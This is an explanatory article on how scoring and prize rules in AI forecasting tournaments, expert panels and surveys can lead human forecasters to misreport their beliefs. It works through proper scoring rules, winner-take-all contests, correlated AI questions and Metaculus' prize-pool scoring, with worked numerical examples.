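# Incentive distortions in AI forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

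## How forecasts about AI are collected, scored and paid for

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions, usually with a probability or a date attached, of what AI systems will be able to do and what will follow from it. Policymakers want them because they have to make decisions before the outcomes are known. Most of the figures in public debate come from contest entrants, members of expert panels and researchers who filled in surveys. What these people stand to gain can lead them to report a number other than the one they believe, or can skew the results by affecting who answers at all. Both effects are called incentive distortions.

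### Tournaments, panels and surveys

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers put the same questions to many people, wait for events to settle them, score everyone and reward the best. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on catastrophic risks, including AI, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters". A standing expert panel answers new questions at regular intervals, so researchers can track how the same people's views change. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run since June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of its first three rounds, with 339 experts. A one-off survey questions a large group of specialists once, so it cannot easily show whether any particular researcher has changed their mind. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace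 and colleagues, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) was 2047, compared with 2061 in results from 2018.

The word superforecaster comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded in the 2010s. The researchers who took part gave the name to the top 2% of forecasters by accuracy in a given year. Murphy and colleagues also count people with excellent records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, though most of the superforecasters qualified through IARPA's tournament. Their skill at forecasting world politics may or may not carry over to AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat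 the best humans on standard questions.

Most questions about AI are about either capabilities or timelines. For a capability question, the organisers fix a date and ask how far AI will have got by then. LEAP's organisers asked what score AI systems would reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, and the median expert expected 75%. Timeline questions are about when a given achievement will arrive, or how likely it is within a given period. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts such questions about "high-level machine intelligence" for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). LEAP's eighth round, which the Institute wrote up in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), included both a timeline question about when AGI would come and a capability question about the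 "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of task that AI agents can complete.

Either kind of question needs a resolution, meaning a stated source that settles the answer on a stated date. The resolution rules can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster believes about AI. LEAP's organisers asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven such problems in 2000 and offers a prize for each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only if it has appeared in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. A solution would therefore have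 had to be published before the end of 2025 to count for 2027, so he gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. The 2% was a sensible answer to the question as worded, but anyone who took it for his opinion of AI's mathematical ability would be badly misled.

### Honesty and calibration

A forecaster's report is honest when the probability they state is the one they believe. A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. People often confuse honesty with calibration, but a forecaster can easily have one without the other.

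Forecasters can be poorly calibrated even when they appear to be honest. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster had given. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or higher, it rained half the time. When he put it between 60% and 79%, it rained 40% of the time. He was too sure of rain, and Brier advised him to adjust his scale.

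Forecasters can also misreport their beliefs and still be well calibrated. An employee of an AI company might privately give each of twenty product milestones a 50% chance but report 80% for every one because her employer likes optimism. If sixteen of the twenty are met, her reports are perfectly calibrated.

An organiser with enough resolved questions can check whether forecasters were calibrated, but not whether they reported what they believed, which makes bad forecasts hard to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Some of those who underestimated progress may have reported their real beliefs, while others may have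 expected faster progress but lowered their forecasts to avoid looking foolish. Both groups would leave the same record. The usual remedy is to choose a scoring rule that makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy.

### Proper scoring rules

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, had exactly this trouble. Forecasters, he wrote, often found it easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and so they ended up "hedging". His solution was to have them state probabilities and to score each by its squared distance from what happened. Let *r* be the probability that the forecaster reports, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

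(*r* − *x*)²

and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score runs from 0 to 2. For yes/no questions that is just double the version here.)

Now take a forecaster who believes that the event has probability *p*. She thinks she will lose (1 − *r*)² with probability *p*, and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*. Her expected loss is

*L*(*r*) = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

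Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pr* + *r*², which rearranges to

*L*(*r*) = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report does not affect the second term, which depends only on how uncertain she thinks the event is. The first term is zero if she reports *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting her belief.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. By her own estimate, the bolder forecast has a 70% chance of scoring better, but it raises her expected loss by 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)².

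A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting honestly, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The standard treatment is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), published as a journal article in 2007. They trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) contains a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), meteorologists, economists and psychologists were developing proper rules into a principled way of judging probability forecasts.

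Good's method is the logarithmic score. The forecaster loses −ln of whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, so −ln *r* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. Her expected loss is −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), which again has its single minimum at *r* = *p*. With a belief of 0.7, the honest report costs her 0.61 on average and a report of 0.9 costs 0.76. The big difference from the Brier score lies near 0 and 1, as the losses for an event that fails to happen make plain:

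| Probability reported | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The same happens when a forecaster gives a tiny probability to something that then occurs. This matters for rare events. Someone who believes a disaster has a 1% chance and reports 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic score, the same understatement adds 0.014, more than 170 times as much. The forecasting site Metaculus uses only variants of the logarithmic score, according to the guide *Scoring Rules*.

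Unlike the squared error, the absolute error between report and outcome, |*r* − *x*|, gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. A forecaster with belief *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, or *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), which is a straight line in *r*. If her belief is above one half, the line slopes downwards, so she does best to report 1. Below one half she should report 0, and at exactly one half every report has the same expected loss. With a belief of 0.7, she expects to lose 0.42 if she reports honestly, 0.34 if she reports 0.9 and 0.30 if she reports 1. An organiser who scored by absolute error would therefore collect zeros and ones from forecasters who were not certain. Gneiting and Raftery make the same criticism of the closely related linear score, which they find intuitively appealing but improper.

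The general recipe for building proper rules can be drawn as a graph for yes/no questions. It starts with any bowl-shaped curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster's report *r* picks out the straight line that just touches the curve at *r*. She is paid the height of that line at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected pay is the line's height at *p*. The curve lies above every such line except at the point of contact, so the line that touches at *p* is the highest one there, and she does best by reporting *p*. Every such curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many. The Brier score, with its sign flipped so that higher is better, comes from the curve *r*² − *r*.

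### The conditions behind the guarantee

All of this assumes that forecasters care only about getting the best expected score. Getting honest reports from real people requires several other conditions, and all of them are harder to meet in AI forecasting.

Pay has to change in proportion to the score. Suppose an organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects $79 if she reports 0.7 and $75 if she reports 0.9, so the proof holds for dollars as well as points. If the organiser instead pays a flat $100 bonus for any score below 0.05, her honest report can never win it, since she scores 0.09 at best. If she reports 0.8, she scores 0.04 when the event happens, so she expects to collect the bonus with probability 0.7. The Brier score is still proper, but the payment rule is not. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*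 that payment in proportion to a proper score is rare outside laboratories. Most real settings are contests with prizes for the top places.

The forecaster also has to be risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average payment. Under the proportional scheme, a report of 0.7 brings $91 if the event happens and $51 if it does not, while a report of 0.5 brings $75 either way. A cautious forecaster will accept a slightly lower average payment to reduce this variation. If she believes the probability is 0.7 and her satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, her best report is about 0.65. An organiser who does not know her attitude to risk will read this shift towards 0.5 as doubt about the event.

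Proper scoring rules work as long as forecasters want only a good score, David Manheim notes in a comment on a forum post about tournament incentives that Nuño Sempere co-wrote. Even a small outside incentive can distort forecasts, because a forecaster's expected score barely drops when the reported probability is slightly off from the believed one. Under the $100 scheme, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.75 loses 25 cents on average, so almost any outside reason to sound a bit more confident would outweigh the loss.

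A question also has to resolve soon enough for someone to pay forecasters for their accuracy. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe connected with AI a 2% chance by 2050 and a 0.3% chance by 2030. A forecaster who answered the 2050 question carefully would wait more than two decades for her score. Ordinary scoring rules depend on an outcome, so Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, looked for another way to score questions that no outcome will ever settle.

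Finally, the choice to answer or abstain must not depend on the forecast. The post Sempere co-wrote describes how a forecaster who wants a good average Brier score has reason to pick easy questions. An honest forecaster with belief *p* expects a Brier loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. If her average so far is 0.16, she expects to worsen it by answering any question on which her belief is between 0.2 and 0.8. She does better to skip those questions, even if her answers would be useful, and every forecast she submits can still be honest. Self-selection can distort surveys in the same way. If researchers who expect rapid progress are more likely to answer a survey about AI than colleagues who find the subject overblown, the median forecast will be too early even if everyone answers honestly.

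## Contests that pay only the top places

Witkowski and colleagues give practical reasons why most organisers of forecasting contests reward only the top places. One large prize attracts more attention than hundreds of small payments, and they doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have become so well known without its $1 million prize. Making one payment is also cheaper and can avoid legal complications. The prize can also be something other than money. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting effort funded by IARPA, gave its top forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference.

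A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only by giving them the best expected score. In a contest with one prize, winning by more doesn't increase the prize and second place earns no more than last, so an entrant will accept a worse expected score for a better chance of finishing first.

### Two forecasters and one question

Suppose Anna and Ben enter a contest with a single question, and the lower Brier score wins the prize. Anna believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and she knows that Ben will report 0.9. If she reports 0.8 and the event happens, she scores 0.04 and loses to Ben's 0.01. If it does not happen, she scores 0.64 and beats Ben's 0.81. Her honest report therefore wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 0.91 instead, she scores 0.0081 when the event happens and beats Ben. This raises her chance of winning to 80% by her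 own estimate, although it also raises her expected Brier score by 0.0121.

Ben can make the same calculation, so he has reason to report more than 0.91. Anna then has reason to go above him, and this ends only when both report 1, although neither is certain the event will happen. They then tie whatever happens, and if the organiser settles ties with a coin toss, each has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can do better by changing only their own report, because any report below 1 wins only if the event does not happen.

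Real contestants seldom know exactly what a rival will report, and most care about more than the prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model both conditions in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Two forecasters receive noisy evidence about one event. Each wants a good score under a proper scoring rule and a bonus for beating the other, and a parameter sets the bonus's weight. Lichtendahl and Winkler worked out a forecaster's best reply to an honest rival and studied the equilibrium when both care about winning, where neither can do better by changing only her own strategy. A competitive forecaster typically reports a probability closer to 0 or 1 than she believes.

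Even a very small bonus can have this effect. Suppose the organiser pays Anna $100 × (1 − Brier score), as in the proportional scheme described earlier, and adds a bonus if she beats Ben, who reports 0.9. Moving her report from 0.8 to 0.91 costs her $1.21 on average and raises her chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points, so any bonus above about $2 makes the move worthwhile. If she were unsure what Ben would report, the move would raise her chance by less, and the bonus would have to be larger.

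This exaggeration also makes the forecasters' records misleading. Even if Anna's beliefs are well calibrated, someone checking her record will see that events she reported at 91% happened only 80% of the time, and will conclude that she is overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who understands her motives can undo the exaggeration and still be well calibrated. But he would have to know how badly she wants to win, and few organisers know that about their entrants. Once Anna and Ben both report 1, he cannot make the correction, because he cannot tell from their reports who believed 0.8 and who believed 0.9.

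### The impossibility theorem

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic contest is strictly incentive-compatible, so a different rule for choosing the winner can't solve the problem unless it involves chance. A contest is deterministic if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins. It is strictly incentive-compatible if an honest report gives every forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever she expects her rivals to do.

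The proof is by counting. Take a contest with one question and hold everyone else's report fixed. Anna's report affects only which outcomes she wins on, and there are four possibilities: she wins whatever happens, only on a yes, only on a no, or never. Among any five different reports, at least two must therefore lead to the same possibility. If those two are 0.6 and 0.7, and Anna believes 0.7, she is exactly as likely to win by reporting 0.6, so honesty is not strictly better. The same argument works with more questions because the number of possibilities, though it has more than 300 digits for ten questions, is still finite, while Anna can choose among infinitely many reports.

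The theorem shows only that some dishonest report does as well as the honest one in some situation, not that it does better. For example, a contest that always gave the prize to the oldest entrant would be deterministic, but nobody could gain by lying in it. The case against the usual contest, in which the highest total score wins, rests on examples like Anna's. Witkowski and colleagues extend hers to any number of entrants and questions and to every strictly proper scoring rule. In their construction, an entrant agrees with her rivals on every question except the last, where she believes 0.8 and they report slightly more, up to 0.9. She wins 20% of the time if she is honest and 80% of the time if she reports 1. An organiser can escape the theorem only by leaving something to chance, for instance by drawing the winner in a lottery that gives better forecasters better odds.

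### Ten questions that share one cause

The problem is worse for questions about AI because their answers tend to be correlated. Suppose a contest has ten questions, each on whether AI will pass a particular capability test by the end of next year. The pace of AI progress determines every answer, so either all ten resolve yes or all ten resolve no. A hundred people enter, and each believes there is a 30% chance that all ten resolve yes. The entrant with the lowest total Brier score wins the only prize, with ties broken at random.

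If all 100 forecasters report 0.3 on all 10 questions, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Now suppose one of them reports 0.29 on every question. If progress is slow and the answers are all no, which happens 70% of the time, her total loss is 10 × 0.29² = 0.841 against everyone else's 0.9, and she wins alone. Lowering her forecasts by one percentage point raises her chance of winning from 1% to 70% and adds only 0.001 to her expected total loss.

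The other 99 can reason in the same way. Someone will report 0.28, someone else 0.27, and the undercutting continues down to 0. When the field has crowded in at 0, though, an entrant does better to report 1, since she will then have few rivals to share with if progress turns out to be fast. Things settle when 70 people report 0 and 30 report 1:

| Report on all ten questions | Entrants | Chance of winning, each |
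|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.7 ÷ 70 = 1% |
| 1 | 30 | 0.3 ÷ 30 = 1% |
| 0.3 (honest) | none | 0% |

Nobody gains by switching. An entrant who moved from 0 to 1 would share the prize with 30 others and have a 0.97% chance, and one who moved from 1 to 0 would have a 0.99% chance. The honest report can never win, because at least 30 people have a perfect score however the questions resolve.

The average of the 100 reports is 0.3, which is what everyone believes, though nobody reported it. An organiser who published the median would announce a forecast of 0. If he invited the best scorers back for a second contest, he would get the 70 people who had declared fast progress impossible after a slow year, or the 30 who had declared it certain after a fast one. The two groups do not differ in skill or belief.

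*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) contains a general theorem about such contests. Once enough people enter, in every equilibrium without randomisation all entries consist entirely of zeros and ones, and every possible pattern of answers appears among them. If a pattern were missing, an entrant could submit it and win outright whenever it occurred. In a field of *n* people, at least one has a chance of winning of at most 1/*n*, and that person would switch to any missing pattern more likely than that. If entrants instead all randomise in the same way, then in a large enough field they choose each pattern with a probability within 1/*n* of its true probability. In such an equilibrium the winner is lucky rather than well calibrated, and an outsider can learn little about the real odds from any single entry.

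The number of entrants the theorem requires depends heavily on whether the questions are correlated. Ten independent questions, each 30% likely to resolve yes, have 1,024 possible patterns of outcomes. The rarest, ten yeses, has a probability of about six in a million, so the theorem requires roughly 170,000 entrants. If all ten questions resolve together, there are only two patterns, and a handful of entrants is enough. A contest about AI progress can therefore reach the all-or-nothing equilibrium with the number of participants such contests actually attract, if its questions are strongly correlated.

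The match between the average report and the average belief also depends on the entrants agreeing with one another. Suppose that 80 of them believe the probability is 0.25 and the other 20 believe it is 0.9, so the average belief is 0.38. All 20 optimists report 1. Five of the others join them, because with 75 people at 0 and 25 at 1, someone who believes 0.25 has the same 1% chance of winning on either side. The average report is then 0.25, well below the average belief. It also doesn't reflect how confident the optimists are, since someone who believes 0.9 and someone who believes 0.99 both report 1.

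### Whether gaming hurts the average

When a question asks for a number instead of a probability, the incentive to misreport takes a different form. Witkowski and colleagues describe three forecasters who all think that every value in a range is equally likely. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, their natural central estimate would be 50. If all three report 50 and the closest forecast wins, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them reports 49 instead, she is closest whenever the result is below 49.5, so her chance rises to almost a half. Reporting 0 would give her only a one-in-four chance, so she does best by reporting a number just above or below 50.

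Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, model a contest in which the closest forecast wins the prize. Each forecaster has one piece of evidence that everybody shares and one of her own. They find that competitors exaggerate what they know privately, and that this makes the average of everybody's forecasts more accurate.

Paying only the top places can make the average forecast more accurate by encouraging forecasters to rely more on their private evidence. Suppose a benchmark score will turn out to be 80. A published trend line that every forecaster has read points to 60, and their private evidence scatters around 80. If honest forecasters trust the two sources equally, each reports the midpoint, and the average of a large group is 70. Averaging cancels the private errors but not the trend line's error, which every forecast shares. If the wish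 to stand out leads forecasters to put three quarters of the weight on their private evidence, the average moves to 75.

The 2013 result and the 70/30 example suggest that a gamed contest can still produce a useful forecast, but they are weak reasons to tolerate gaming. Witkowski and colleagues object that the 2013 comparison is with a simple average of honest reports, which is not the best way to combine them. Other methods, such as averaging the forecasts and then pushing the result away from 0.5, consistently do better in practice, and they can take advantage of honest reports. A good average also doesn't help anyone who needs to know what a particular expert thinks, or who uses the contest to find good forecasters.

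### Asking more questions

Many organisers believe that asking plenty of questions solves the problem of misreporting. The argument has some force, because misreporting adds to a forecaster's expected loss on every question. That loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck on the total grows only with the square root of that number. Over a long contest, a forecaster who misreports ought to fall behind.

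Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) call this belief folklore and test it in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. As an example, they quote the statistician David Aldous, who wrote in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021) that "in the long run" honesty is best. This is a little unfair to him, because he was describing expected scores and mentions at the end of the same article that a player who only wants to win should not report truthfully.

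Their counterexample concerns a contestant who is far better than the rest. Every question has a true probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and one forecaster, call her Clara, knows which. Her rivals know nothing and report 0.5 throughout. If Clara reports *r* for the likelier answer each time, a little algebra shows that she beats them as long as the share of questions that go against her stays below

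(1.5 − *r*)/2

If she honestly reports 0.9, she wins with upsets on up to 30% of the questions. If she hedges by reporting 0.7, she wins with upsets on up to 40%. In a contest of 32 questions, these limits are 9 and 12 upsets. Hedging therefore lets her win when there are 10, 11 or 12 upsets, and it never makes her lose a contest she would otherwise have won. It raises her expected Brier loss by 0.04 per question, but her lead is large enough to absorb the increase.

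Monroe and colleagues proved that, in a setting like Clara's, no equilibrium exists in which everybody reports probabilities close to their beliefs, and that adding questions does not remove the problem. When the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, "close" means a typical distance of about 0.04. They describe their result as the first to show that a well-informed contestant can gain by moderating her reports.

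Clara gains very little by hedging, though. She expects only about three upsets in 32 questions, so she wins 99.92% of the time if she reports honestly and just over 99.99% if she hedges. If she put even slight value on a good score for its own sake, she would report 0.9. The theorem shows that honesty need not become the best strategy in a long contest, but it gives much less reason to think that runaway favourites will distort their forecasts by much.

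In a short contest, Clara would do the opposite. With one question and one uninformed rival, Monroe and colleagues find that she reports certainty in the more likely answer, while the rival picks 0 or 1 at random and still wins 30% of the time. So which way a contestant misreports depends on where she thinks she stands. Someone who trails gambles to make her score vary more, and someone with a comfortable lead hedges to make it vary less. A public leaderboard helps both by showing them where they stand.

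The paper also gives conditions under which two contestants will report nearly what they believe. Each must be quite uncertain how their scores will differ. The possible differences must be spread smoothly, so that ties hardly ever matter. Neither contestant may expect to win or lose by a wide margin, which in practice means that each puts her own chance of winning between about 20% and 80%. Then a slightly better score adds roughly the same chance of winning whether the contestant is a little ahead or a little behind. Her chance of the prize therefore rises almost in proportion to her score, which is the kind of payment under which a proper scoring rule works.

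Adding questions brings such a pair's reports closer to their beliefs. The largest gap between belief and report shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions. But if one of the two is even slightly more skilled, a longer contest also widens the gap between their scores, until the weaker one has no real chance of winning and the third condition fails. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect near-honest reports in contests of moderate length between well-matched rivals.

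They proved this only for two contestants and offer a conjecture for larger fields. In a typical contest, a group of good forecasters is ahead of many weaker ones, and each member of the group has to beat the best score among all the others, which is likely to be a lucky one. Even a very good forecaster is then in the same position as someone who is behind, and has reason to exaggerate her forecasts.

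Their model also assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions are not. In the contest where all ten questions resolve together, they amount to a single question, and so would a hundred like them. Witkowski and colleagues make the related point that if questions can be exact copies of each other, no contest design can reliably find the best forecaster by asking more of them. An organiser who adds fifty more benchmark thresholds to an AI contest may gain very little information about who forecasts best.

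### Winners who are merely lucky

Even if everyone in a contest is honest, the winner may not be a particularly good forecaster. Aldous showed this by simulating contests in which 300 honest contestants answered 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. The contestants differed only in accuracy, from those who always reported the true probability to those who missed it by 0.3, too high or too low at random.

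In a head-to-head contest, a contestant who misses by 0.1 beats one who misses by 0.15 about 78% of the time. In the full field of 300, however, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

For example, if every question is a fair coin toss, a perfect forecaster reports 0.5 each time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. A weaker forecaster who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects a worse score of 26, but her total varies, and she has about one chance in seven of beating 25. A hundred people like her will almost certainly include several who do. The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, so having many of them barely improves their chance of taking a top place, while each mediocre forecaster adds a separate chance of a lucky score.

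The effect weakens when nobody in the field is close to perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error, so that the best contestants missed by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, better forecasters did win more often than worse ones, but the winners were still less concentrated among the best than one would guess. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Van der Eng (2025) tried other scoring rules. The logarithmic score was among those that performed best, but none removed the paradox. Van der Eng also found that contestants who always report 0 or 1 do no better than those who stay near the true probability. In a long contest with independent questions, then, an entrant gains from modest noise but not from extreme forecasts, unlike in the contest with ten linked questions.

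Aldous acknowledges his model's weakest assumption, that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts cover fewer of the possible answers than those of his simulated contestants. He also quotes evidence that forecasting skill lasts. A study of the Good Judgment Project by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others found that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years running across hundreds of questions, which luck alone would not produce. Staying accurate on new questions after being named in the top 2% is much better evidence of skill than winning a single contest.

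In the simulations, the most accurate people in Aldous's first field lose because their forecasts are too good and too alike. If one of them wanted the prize, she would have to misreport her beliefs by adding errors to her forecasts on purpose.

### The basketball contest of 2017

The statistician Andrew Landgraf has described doing something close to this in a forecasting contest he won in 2017. The data-science site Kaggle runs the contest each year on the American college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams and may submit up to two sets of forecasts. Landgraf, who worked at the research organisation Battelle, beat more than 440 competitors, and the top five received prizes.

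Kaggle interviewed Landgraf afterwards, and *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post, reprints part of his account. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, which he fitted to the entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and everybody's entries 10,000 times and chose the pair of entries, out of many candidates, that finished in the top five most often. He estimated that this pair had a 25% chance of winning a prize, compared with 15% for his plain best forecasts.

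Those figures are his own model's estimates, and they compare one entry with two, so some of the gain may have come from having a second entry. The method is still a clear case of incentive distortion, because Landgraf chose his forecasts for their chance of winning a prize, not for their accuracy. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, he said that luck plays a big part in such contests and that the goal is to "maximize that luck". Witkowski and colleagues, who use his win as their main real-world example, object to the dishonest forecasts and also to the time entrants spend modelling their rivals instead of forecasting the event.

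In a talk about the 2015 contest, Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341, advised future entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. He reported that most of the top teams had done this, as had most of the bottom teams. We would expect this pattern if gambling increases the spread of scores without raising their average. Studying only the winners would therefore make bold forecasters look more skilled than they are.

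Monroe and colleagues cite two field cases of winners who exaggerate, Landgraf's basketball contest and a contest about the events of 2022 run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Neither contest was about AI, so they give reason to expect exaggeration in AI contests but do not measure it there. The basketball case is convincing because the winner explained what he had done. Entries alone would not have revealed it, and they will not reveal it in an AI contest either.

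An AI contest would be easier to game in one respect. Landgraf had to model dozens of separate games, but if one cause drives most of the answers, an entrant needs to guess only whether progress will be fast or slow and which of those outcomes fewer entrants have backed relative to its probability. To estimate how common this strategy is, an organiser could ask the same entrants the same questions twice, once for the prize and once in a private survey with no ranking, and compare the answers.

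## Prize pools, relative scores and withheld information

Organisers can divide a prize pool among many entrants according to their scores, as Metaculus does, instead of paying only the top places. A slightly better score then earns slightly more money, and no single place matters as much as first place does in a winner-take-all contest. But because the pool is fixed, entrants still earn more by outscoring one another, which gives them a reason to withhold information. Metaculus also makes payments grow faster than scores, which gives some entrants a reason to gamble.

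### Scores measured against other people

A relative score compares a forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus' version is the Peer score. If *r* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, then

Peer score = 100 × (ln *r* − the average of everyone else's ln *r*)

and higher is better. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Peer scores on any one question always add up to zero.

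Suppose Dora finds a line in a regulatory filing suggesting that an AI company will release its next model by June. She believes the probability is 0.9, and nine other forecasters, who have not read the filing, all report 0.6. If she reports 0.9, she gains 41 points if the model comes out and loses 139 if it does not, so she expects about 23 points. Her report does not affect the others' average score, so subtracting that average changes the expected score of every report she could make by the same amount, and the honest report still has the highest expected score.

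Now suppose Dora posts a comment about the filing and the other nine move to 0.9. Anyone who consults the site sees a much better forecast, but her Peer score is zero whatever the outcome, so she loses all 23 of her points.

Metaculus also publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a fixed reference instead of with other people's forecasts. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Mentioning the filing would not change Dora's Baseline score. But if the organiser divided a fixed pool according to Baseline scores, sharing would still cost her money, because the other nine would score better and take more of the pool.

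Both scores are averages over the whole time a question is open, and a forecaster scores zero until she first answers. In one Metaculus example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. Her daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average 27. Someone who expects to score above zero therefore has a reason to answer early.

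### From scores to money

Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each entrant's Peer scores over a tournament, counting skipped questions as zero, and squared the total. Each entrant's share of the prize pool is their square divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Entrants with negative totals get nothing. In tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, Metaculus redistributes prizes below $50 to higher scorers.

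In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains on Metaculus' behalf why it squares forecasters' Peer totals to divide the prize pool. Paying in proportion to the total gave every forecaster a very small share. The previous rule, which used an exponential, would have given the best forecaster 41% of the pool on average across past tournaments, which Metaculus thought too much. Squaring gives the best forecaster 21% and the top ten 73%. A forecaster who joins halfway through gets a quarter of what she would otherwise have earned. Questions that everybody finds easy, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, don't affect payouts, because everyone's Peer score on them is zero.

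Squaring also rewards risk. An entrant who is certain of 10 points earns 100 in squared units, while one with an even chance of 0 or 20 expects the same 10 points but earns 200 on average. How far this pulls a forecast away from the forecaster's belief depends on how many points she has already. Suppose Dora is on the last question of a tournament, believes the probability is 0.7, and knows that everyone else reports 0.5. If her share of the pool is small, so that the sum of squares hardly changes with her score, a little calculus shows that her best report satisfies

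reported odds = believed odds × (her total if yes ÷ her total if no)

as long as both totals are positive. When she has plenty of points, the two totals are nearly equal and she reports almost what she believes. When she has few, one wrong answer can wipe out her total, and since a negative total pays the same as zero, she may as well go to 0.999, the highest probability that Metaculus accepts.

| Dora's position before the last question or questions | Report with the best expected prize | Gain over reporting 0.7 |
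|---|---|---|
| 600 points, one question left | 0.735 | under 0.1% |
| 100 points, one question left | 0.999 | 52% |
| 600 points, ten questions left that all resolve together | 0.999 | 90% |

A good forecaster might have a total of 600 after 30 questions. Metaculus describes its method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and the first row supports this. The last row shows how much this depends on the questions being independent. Metaculus usually gives lower weight to questions it judges to be highly correlated. If each of the ten linked questions had a weight of 0.1, together they would count as one question, and Dora would go back to reporting about 0.735.

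Weights for linked questions work only if the organiser spots the link beforehand. The link is easy to spot between ten thresholds on the same benchmark, but harder between separate questions about chip sales, a company's revenue and a mathematics test, all of which may depend on the pace of AI progress.

An entrant who already holds more than a quarter of the pool has the opposite incentive and does better to play safe, like a strong favourite in a winner-take-all contest. Her share can't exceed 100%, so each extra point adds less to it than the one before.

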